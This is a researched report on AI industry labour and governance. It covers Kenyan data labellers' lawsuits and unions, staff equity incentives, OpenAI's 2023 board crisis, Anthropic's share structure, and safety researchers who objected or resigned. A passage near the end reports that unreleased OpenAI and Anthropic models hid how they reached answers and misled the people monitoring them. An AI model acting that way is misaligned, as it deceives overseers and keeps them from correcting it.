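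The union has survived without gaining much formal power. About a year after the vote, its secretary, James Oyange, told Nonprofit Quarterly that the organisers had filed their registration papers and heard nothing from the ministry. It is unclear whether the government ever registered the union. Oyange also said that conditions had generally worsened after the French outsourcing group Teleperformance merged with Majorel. In 2025, moderators' unions from nine countries, including Kenya, formed a global alliance to bargain with technology companies. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators* lists the alliance as active. The Kenyan union was still campaigning in June 2026, when it joined a coalition demanding an international convention on platform work, according to The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026).

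### Can workers sue the client?

The main Kenyan court cases concern Facebook moderation and are against Meta and its contractors, not OpenAI. They matter to AI data workers because they test whether a client can be liable for people it did not formally hire.

Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, sued in May 2022, alleging poor conditions and dismissal for trying to organise a union. About 185 other moderators sued in March 2023, after Sama had given up its Facebook contract. They say that Majorel, which took over the work, refused to hire them. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, their lawyers allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. Meta argued that it was not the moderators' employer and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. Settlement talks failed in October 2023.

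In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases against Meta could go ahead. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the court did not uphold a lower court's order that had suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on pay. The moderators therefore had to wait for a trial without that income.

The labour court postponed rulings in the moderators' case that were due in February 2026, and one claimant, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long case had made it harder to find work, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica described this as a ruling in the moderators' favour, but it settled only a point of procedure. The case returned to court on 19 October, with claims that include human trafficking, unlawful termination and union-busting, according to Radio Generation's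 *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). No court has yet decided whether those claims are true. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

Kenya's parliament may stop future workers from bringing such cases. Less than two months after the appeal ruling, a bill appeared that sets out who is responsible for outsourced staff. In December 2024 President William Ruto told Sama's representatives that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", according to Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026). His promise was premature because the bill was still before parliament. The National Assembly passed it on 19 August 2026, and in late September it awaited the president's signature.

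The bill would make contractors answer for workers' claims and free clients such as Meta from liability, according to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026). The majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, presented it as a gain for workers because it recognises remote outsourcing staff as employees, allAfrica reported. The bill could do both, giving workers a clearer claim against the contractor and a weaker one, or none, against the wealthier client. Thirty-five workers and The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, had asked the High Court to stop the bill. In June the judge ruled that they could not challenge a law that did not yet exist, according to Radio Generation's *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature*.

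In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan groups gave Teleperformance three months to enter mediation over its Kenyan operations, Africanews' *Teleperformance Kenya faces allegations over workers' rights* (2026) reported. They allege that moderators can face disturbing material for more than eight hours a day. If mediation fails, they may sue in France, where large companies have a legal duty to guard against abuses in their operations.

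### Google's raters and xAI's tutors

American data workers earn far more, but their disputes have followed a similar course. In 2023 staff of the contractor Accenture began organising after they had to handle lewd prompts for Google's Bard chatbot, and they voted that November to unionise. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, treated Google as a joint employer, one that shares enough control over workers to have to bargain with them. Google appealed. The Alphabet Workers Union eventually signed an agreement with Accenture alone, covering 25 people. The agreement bans keystroke logging and guarantees remote work, terms that Accenture could grant without Google.

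GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi, employs people who rate and rewrite the answers of Google's Gemini. Some of them had pressed for equal pay and better conditions. Direct hires earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for similar work. In September 2025 Wired reported that more than 200 raters had lost their jobs the previous month in at least two rounds of layoffs. Two filed complaints with the labour board, alleging that GlobalLogic had dismissed them for speaking up about pay and conditions. Google said the contractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

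In September 2025 xAI dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people who labelled data for its Grok chatbot, according to Business Insider. The company, which called these workers tutors, said it wanted fewer generalists and more specialists. xAI had hired many of the tutors directly, so outsourcing cannot fully explain data workers' weak position.

The largest recent job losses were again in Nairobi. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a major contract, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). By then Sama was labelling AI training data for Meta. Weeks before the layoffs, Swedish media had quoted Kenyan annotators who said they saw naked people and private homes in footage from Meta's smart glasses. Sama's managers never publicly linked the layoffs to this coverage, but some employees blamed the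 colleagues who had talked to the press, PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* reported.

### Why data workers have so little leverage

Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes staff researchers' bargaining power to high demand for scarce talent and contrasts their mobility with the position of gig and contract workers. A contracting firm can train a new labeller quickly, and Nairobi has many educated people looking for work. Specialist raters with advanced degrees are harder to find, but GlobalLogic has laid off some of them too.

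Employers can remove a troublesome worker on a short contract by letting it run out. Confidentiality agreements stop workers from describing their work to the public, and workers who read the terms cautiously sometimes don't discuss it with a lawyer or doctor either. The companies share information with each other more freely. When Kauna Malgwi, a former Sama moderator, asked Facebook for the personal data it held on her, the reply indicated that Sama had passed some of it on, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Oyange believes recruiters blacklisted known organisers, and contacts at one company said it had rejected Oyange's application for that reason.

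Even well-organised contract workers may be bargaining with a company that doesn't control the budget. A contractor that raises wages has to charge the client more or accept a lower profit, and the client can move the work elsewhere. Researchers at OpenAI can take their demands directly to the people who control the budget, while Sama's labellers could take theirs only to a supplier.

### Is the work better than the local alternatives?

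Contractors defend the pay and conditions they offer. In 2023 Sama put its monthly pay at 26,600 to 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323), which it called more than double the minimum wage and well above a living wage, according to Condia. More recently it has claimed to offer four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support. The workers' dismay when the OpenAI contract ended supports the contractors' case, because people who had read the material still wanted the job.

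The dispute is mainly over how the labellers' pay compares with the minimum wage, not over the monthly figures. A basic wage of $170 and a $70 bonus come to about 29,600 shillings a month, within Sama's range. Kenya has no single minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, more than most of the labellers took home. This comparison is slightly unfair to Sama because it sets pay after tax against a legal minimum before tax, but Sama's own lowest figure, $1.46 an hour after tax, is still nowhere near double that minimum. PressAfrik reported that Fairwork, a research project that grades labour standards, gave Sama 3 points out of 10.

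The evidence on health is harder to reconcile with the contractors' case. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. The diagnoses are part of the moderators' lawsuit, and the moderators had watched videos as well as read text, so the rate among ChatGPT's labellers could be lower. Still, a wage that is better than the alternatives may not cover years of illness after the job ends, and workers who did not know what the job involved could not weigh that risk before accepting it.

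Better pay would have cost OpenAI very little. At $12.50 an hour, the $200,000 in contracts would have paid for 16,000 hours of work, so doubling take-home pay would have added $21,000 to $32,000 before tax. When Perrigo's investigation appeared, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors that valued it at $29 billion.

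## How do owners and investors shape safety decisions?

Owners and investors seldom decide how long a model stays in testing. They have more influence over who makes that decision, how much money and computing power that person has, and what staff lose if a release is delayed.

Owners influence safety decisions most directly by appointing directors, because a board can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders usually elect directors with one vote per share, but a company can issue shares with extra votes or none. Investors without votes can still refuse to put in more money. Some also supply the developer's computing power, as Microsoft did for OpenAI and as Amazon and Google do for Anthropic, and a developer that loses its supplier can't train its next model on time. Researchers who are paid partly in equity have the same interest in a high share price as investors, so they may favour an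 early release even if no one asks them to.

### How staff turn shares into money

AI developers typically promise new employees shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, and hand them over in instalments, a process called vesting. Vesting commonly takes four years, with nothing in the first year, and employees who leave early lose whatever has not yet vested.

Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so many developers hold tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion.

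A delayed release can lower the price employees get for their shares. In a hypothetical example, an engineer at an unlisted developer has 40,000 shares, of which 20,000 have vested, and may sell 4,000 of the vested shares in a tender offer at $100 each. Safety staff then find a problem, the company postpones its next model by six months, and the investors cut their offer to $75 a share.

| Invented example | Release on time ($100 a share) | Release delayed ($75 a share) |
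|---|---|---|
| Cash from selling 4,000 shares | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| 16,000 vested shares the engineer keeps | $1,600,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 20,000 shares still to vest | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,000,000** | **$3,000,000** |

The delay costs the engineer $1 million, but only $100,000 of that is cash. The rest of the loss disappears if the price recovers once the model launches. If the investors withdraw their offer, the engineer gets no cash until the next offer. A recent hire with options can lose proportionally more. For example, an option to buy at $60 falls in value from $40 to $15, a loss of more than 60%.

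The engineer could still gain financially from the delay if releasing on time risked an accident that would cut the share price to $50. The delay would cost $25 a share for certain but avoid a possible loss of $50, so it would pay only if the chance of an accident were above 50%. Equity gives staff a reason to prevent accidents, but only to the extent that the damage lowers the share price.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in equity, an average of $44 million each, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Early staff hold far more than recent ones. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 5,100 employees had more than $1 million each, while the research firm Sacra put the number of current and former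 employees with that much in vested equity at about 2,800. Both firms relied on models because Anthropic did not disclose individual holdings.

Anthropic employees held around 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, as Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. Because that price is so low, an option's value rises and falls by almost the same amount as a share's. On the first day of trading, the share price fell from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the close, a paper loss of $1.4 million for anyone with 100,000 shares. The fall did not involve a safety dispute, but staff now see every day how the market reacts to company news.

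Equity can make it harder to resign. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. OpenAI went further for a time and tied departing employees' vested equity to a promise of silence. But equity that employees can sell makes resigning easier, since someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign on principle. Anthropic let staff sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and will let them sell up to another 35% after its annual results, so more of them may soon be able to afford to leave.

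Many of these employees also plan to give shares away. Those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged, as Mint reported in *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one. A pledge reduces what an employee personally gains from a high share price, but the employee may still care about the price because the charity gains from it too.

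### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's staff, board and investors clashed openly in November 2023. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The board's directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity and no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME explained in *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Investors had accepted a cap on their returns. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, much of it in computing power, had no seat on the board.

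The board's six members were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati had raised concerns about Altman's honesty and management. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned the same day.

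Microsoft learned of the board's decision to remove Altman minutes before the public did. Neither Microsoft nor the venture investors could vote to reverse it, so they pressed for Altman's return. Some of the investors also explored suing the directors. Talks broke down on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

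The next day OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board reinstated him and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Nearly all of them eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. If they had left, the directors would have kept the legal right to run OpenAI but had almost no staff.

The staff also had a share sale pending. The venture firm Thrive Capital was preparing a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure under discussion in January. Altman's dismissal put the offer in doubt.

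Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following year. The tender offer went ahead after Altman returned.

People still disagree about how far Altman's dismissal concerned safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. Two months later Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors also testified in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against the company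 that Altman had misled them. The two accounts overlap, because a board that cannot trust what it is told about safety cannot oversee it, even if no particular product has alarmed it.

### Why did almost everyone sign?

Since 96% of the staff signed, comparing signers with non-signers reveals little about their motives. Money is the obvious explanation. The tender offer would have let employees turn shares into cash within weeks, and a collapse of the company would have made their remaining shares worthless. Microsoft offered to match their pay, but it was unclear whether that would cover their OpenAI equity. Business Insider later reported that many employees had not wanted to work at Microsoft. They could still gain by signing, because if the threat succeeded they would keep their jobs and their shares.

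Loyalty to Altman cannot explain all the signatures. He had hired or promoted many of the signatories, and some publicly supported him throughout the weekend. But Sutskever had voted to dismiss him and Murati had supplied complaints, and both still asked for his return. Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted the harm to OpenAI, which suggests he signed more out of fear that the company would collapse than because of any change of mind about Altman.

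The directors did little to calm that fear. According to the staff letter, they told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, but a poor way to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. Toner later said that employees had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return or the end of OpenAI, and that some feared retaliation.

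In the letter, employees also complained that the board had given no written evidence for its allegations despite repeated requests. This failure probably mattered most. Because of their equity, employees stood to lose money by siding with the board, so they needed a strong reason to do it, and the board gave them only one sentence of explanation. A fuller explanation might not have won over a majority, but it might have persuaded enough people to keep the company running. Nobody can test this now. Signatories who say today that they acted out of loyalty or principle also became much richer, so it is hard to tell how much money influenced them.

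### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns less than a quarter of the stock but appoints every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. Microsoft owns slightly more stock than the Foundation and has no comparable power.

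The Foundation could therefore repeat what the old board did, and Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks this is a flaw. Fried and Idan Reiter found only three companies that had given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop licensing the brand in Israel. Unilever lost billions in market value after boycotts and divestment by state pension funds. It then gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

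Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats, Altman kept his job, and prominent safety researchers later left. Fried told Gioino that the guardians had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission".

Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and their cases are only loosely comparable. The Ben & Jerry's directors were fighting a parent company with different aims, while OpenAI's directors lost to their own staff, whom they had hardly tried to persuade. Such a study would also leave out successes that drew little attention.

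Under the current structure, shareholders cannot vote out OpenAI's directors. The directors answer to the Foundation, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in practice most of them supervise themselves. Fried also says that Altman selected the current board. The main outside check is the state attorneys general, who required the Foundation to focus on safety and security as a condition of the restructuring. Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask them to relax the terms if its structure got in the way of a stock-market listing at a good price.

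None of this removes the pressure that defeated the old board. If the Foundation vetoed a release that the staff thought essential, they could threaten to leave again, and this time their shares would be worth far more.

### Anthropic as a listed company

During the weekend of OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Israel said it could not. At the time, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chose one of the company's five directors. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust would not be able to remove the chief executive even once it could choose three of the five (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

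The trust is more powerful now, and elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through its single Class T share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They still cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, but they can replace most of the directors who could.

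The seven co-founders control most other votes. Under the October 2026 listing documents, a company they own, Founder LLC, has one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. If Anthropic issues more ordinary shares, the founders' share gains votes to keep that proportion, as Libnanews explained in *Anthropic*. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so Amodei needs the support of at least three others. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

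Public investors buy Class A shares with one vote each. All Class A holders together would have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and no say over the trust's four directors. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from some protections for small shareholders because it counts as a controlled company. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic warned investors that its structure may lead to decisions that "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock", as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

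The founders' privilege ends, after a transition, if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. The trust would keep its directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect the others. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover difficult.

Employees also have a small formal role. They receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no right to profits. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the number each employee receives depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. thezvi concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, early employees have the most influence, because they tend to own more stock and may pledge a larger proportion of it. Under an earlier version of the arrangement, a large enough majority of investors could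 abolish the trust. Fried praised that version because the threat of abolition would keep the trustees moderate. If employees now share that power, the trustees have to worry about how staff will react, as OpenAI's directors should have done.

The structure frees the founders from shareholders who want faster releases, but they still have reasons to care about the share price. Each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with around $4 billion.

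Suppliers may exert stronger pressure. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. According to thezvi, the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion for cloud computing, whether it uses the capacity or not. Google and Amazon hold non-voting stock, but Anthropic must pay them regardless. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it can afford to hold back a model for some months, but it might not be able to afford a pause of several years.

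On listing day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems' safety and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have the votes to keep that promise. If they broke it, public shareholders could not stop them, so the trust and the directors it appoints would have to.

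### Investors in the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's investors had already faced a test earlier in 2026, when the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Fortune (2026) reported that the contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of annual revenue. But the threatened "supply chain risk" label also put other business at risk.

Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic. But when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came up in a meeting with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Other investors kept quiet too, and one said that speaking up might make things worse. Jassy also met Amodei, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to seek a settlement.

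After the Pentagon applied the label, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote a letter expressing concern about it, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Investors could support this objection without endorsing Anthropic's limits, since any supplier might be labelled next. Investors privately tried to end the clash, and some disliked Amodei's hard line. Anthropic went to court anyway. Investors who want a company to give way have limited leverage when it has plenty of cash and the disputed contract is small.

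### What shareholder votes can do

Shareholders of listed companies can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Alphabet, which owns Google, faced ten in June 2026, and all failed. Most were only requests for a report. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of the votes through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates how the votes would have gone without Class B shares, assuming every Class B holder sided with the board.

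| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Make AI oversight a formal duty of the audit committee | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use in AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% |
| Give every share one vote | 31.10% | 95.9% |

The founders' votes probably defeated the proposal for equal voting, but the proposals about AI would have failed even without those votes. Most outside shareholders apparently either trusted Alphabet's management on AI or did not think these reports would help. None of the ten proposals asked Google to refuse military work, although hundreds of its employees had demanded that in April. Those employees couldn't have voted with their stock awards, because Alphabet pays staff in Class C shares, which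 have no votes.

The results in 2025 were similar. Alphabet defeated three proposals for studies of AI's risks to free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). The investor network PRI recorded 14.29% support for an independent assessment of how Google's AI-driven advertising affects human rights. A proposal can have some effect without passing, but it is unclear whether shareholder pressure prompted Alphabet to create a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025. Alphabet later cited that committee as a reason to reject the audit committee proposal.

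Some shareholder proposals never reach a vote. In 2025 Amazon asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, to let it leave twelve proposals off its ballot, and the commission's staff agreed to only five. In 2026, without a staff review, none of the seven proposals Amazon wanted to exclude came to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* by the shareholder advisory firm Glass Lewis.

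Companies can pay heavily for ignoring such warnings. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reported. The risk they raised was expensive even for Meta, but they cannot outvote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes.

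## What happens to employees who raise safety objections?

Most safety objections at an AI company start in a conversation with a manager. If that doesn't resolve the objection, the employee can go to a safety committee or the board, look for support among colleagues, and eventually talk to outsiders or resign. At each stage, the company's easiest response is often to agree without changing anything.

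### Managers, committees and boards

In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for OpenAI, told chief executive Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, according to *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

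Executives can also reject an objection, as OpenAI's did when two employees asked for better monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. Or they can reorganise, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it dissolved its mission alignment team, whose seven members worked to keep the company true to its founding aim of benefiting humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said its research was "wrapping up" and became "chief futurist", Tech Brew reported. The change left employees with one fewer place to raise doubts about the mission, though nothing suggests that OpenAI made it to silence anyone.

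Safety committees have a mixed record. OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models before release, and Kokotajlo said it rarely slowed anything down. He had heard that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch when it found out. Microsoft denied this, saying that the Indian tests used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved its first GPT-4 product in 2023.

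Employees can persuade a committee more easily when they have a failed test to show it. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers reported safety problems found in internal testing, according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*. The researchers had measurements of one model, and the company already had a procedure for weighing them. Kokotajlo, by contrast, wanted a different strategy for the whole company, which no committee was responsible for considering.

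Going to the board is riskier, because directors can question executives about an objection but executives still decide who keeps a job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, took security concerns to the directors. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and that the alleged leak was a pretext.

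### Colleagues and outsiders

For a time OpenAI tolerated a lot of open criticism from its staff. In 2026 the safety researcher Tomek Korbak wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that he could say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. OpenAI later dismissed both men, for reasons that remain in dispute, and thezvi then collected their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

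Campaigning among colleagues can also lead to a dispute over whether an employee resigned. An engineer at DeepMind's London offices handed out flyers against Google's work for the Israeli government, asking colleagues "Is your paycheck worth this?" He also emailed them, urging them to unionise. After his meetings with a manager, Google concluded that he had resigned. He denies this and has brought a claim for unfair dismissal, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. Google DeepMind disputes his account.

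An employee can also approach auditors, reporters or lawmakers outside the company. The company decides which of these contacts to permit, and can investigate the rest as leaks. Some employees therefore speak anonymously. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that had hidden how they reached their answers or misled the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold a model back "even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

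Anonymity makes it safer for employees to give such warnings, but it also makes the warnings harder to assess because readers can't tell which sources saw the tests themselves. Congressman Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, but they would then lose the anonymity that had let them speak.

### What resignations have changed

A company cannot discipline former employees, but it can still hold them to their contracts. It usually responds to their public criticism with a general statement or not at all.

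| Resignation | Main claim | Company's reply | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | OpenAI would not behave responsibly as AI neared human level | Proud of its safety record; welcomes debate | Helped organise a staff letter on the right to warn; no known change in OpenAI's pace |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Altman agreed there was more to do | OpenAI announced a new safety committee that month; the link is unproven |
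| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | None reported | None known |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising would tempt OpenAI to break its own rules | Ads would carry labels and not influence answers | None known |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly | No direct reply reported; two senior colleagues agreed in part | Wide public debate; both chief executives then endorsed a slower pace |
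| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI's culture was not careful enough | It pauses training or holds back models when necessary | None known |

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in the same month as Leike, whose complaint about computing power was part of a broader objection to the company's priorities. Neither signed the letter that Kokotajlo's group published in June 2024, but their departures encouraged others to speak out, including William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February and objected to releasing systems first and fixing them afterwards. The group asked AI companies to let employees report risks anonymously and to stop using contracts that forbid criticism. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline".

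Sharma and Hitzig resigned within days of each other. Sharma, a senior safety researcher who planned to study poetry after leaving, published a two-page letter with footnotes warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises. A complaint that broad is hard for a company to answer or for outsiders to check. Hitzig made a narrower complaint in The New York Times, arguing that people had confided in ChatGPT to an unprecedented degree and that a business built on advertising would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". Anyone can test that prediction by watching whether OpenAI keeps its promises about ads.

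Coxon's resignation had by far the largest visible effect, partly because of its timing. It came days after an outside report on the Hugging Face attack, and the employees' July letter had already raised the idea of slowing down. Coxon was also harder to dismiss as a lone dissenter once Anthropic's own staff had joined in. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan. Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed slower development soon afterwards, a shift that Coxon probably hastened more than caused. Coxon later repeated the warning in testimony, the subject of a video that accompanied CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

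David Robinson had led the writing of safety reports for 12 major OpenAI model releases and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he criticised OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, and that they get worse as models become more capable. He wanted AI developers to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, and thought the pressure to change would have to come from outside.

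OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before Robinson's essay appeared, so the essay did not cause the cancellation. This gives some support to the company's claim that it holds models back. But OpenAI cancelled the model after testing a finished version, and Robinson's complaint was that planning should prevent such failures earlier.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, led the team that wrote the rules for how people may use its products. In October 2025 Altman announced a mode that would let verified adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Beiermeister told colleagues she opposed it. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that she also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation material, and its means of keeping adult content away from teenagers, were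 too weak.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode", in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. An advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the plan for adult mode, according to Thubron (2026), in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*.

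Landymore hints that the accusation arose from a mentoring programme for women that Beiermeister founded, but nobody has published what the colleague alleged. It would help to know whether the complaint came before or after her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar complaints.

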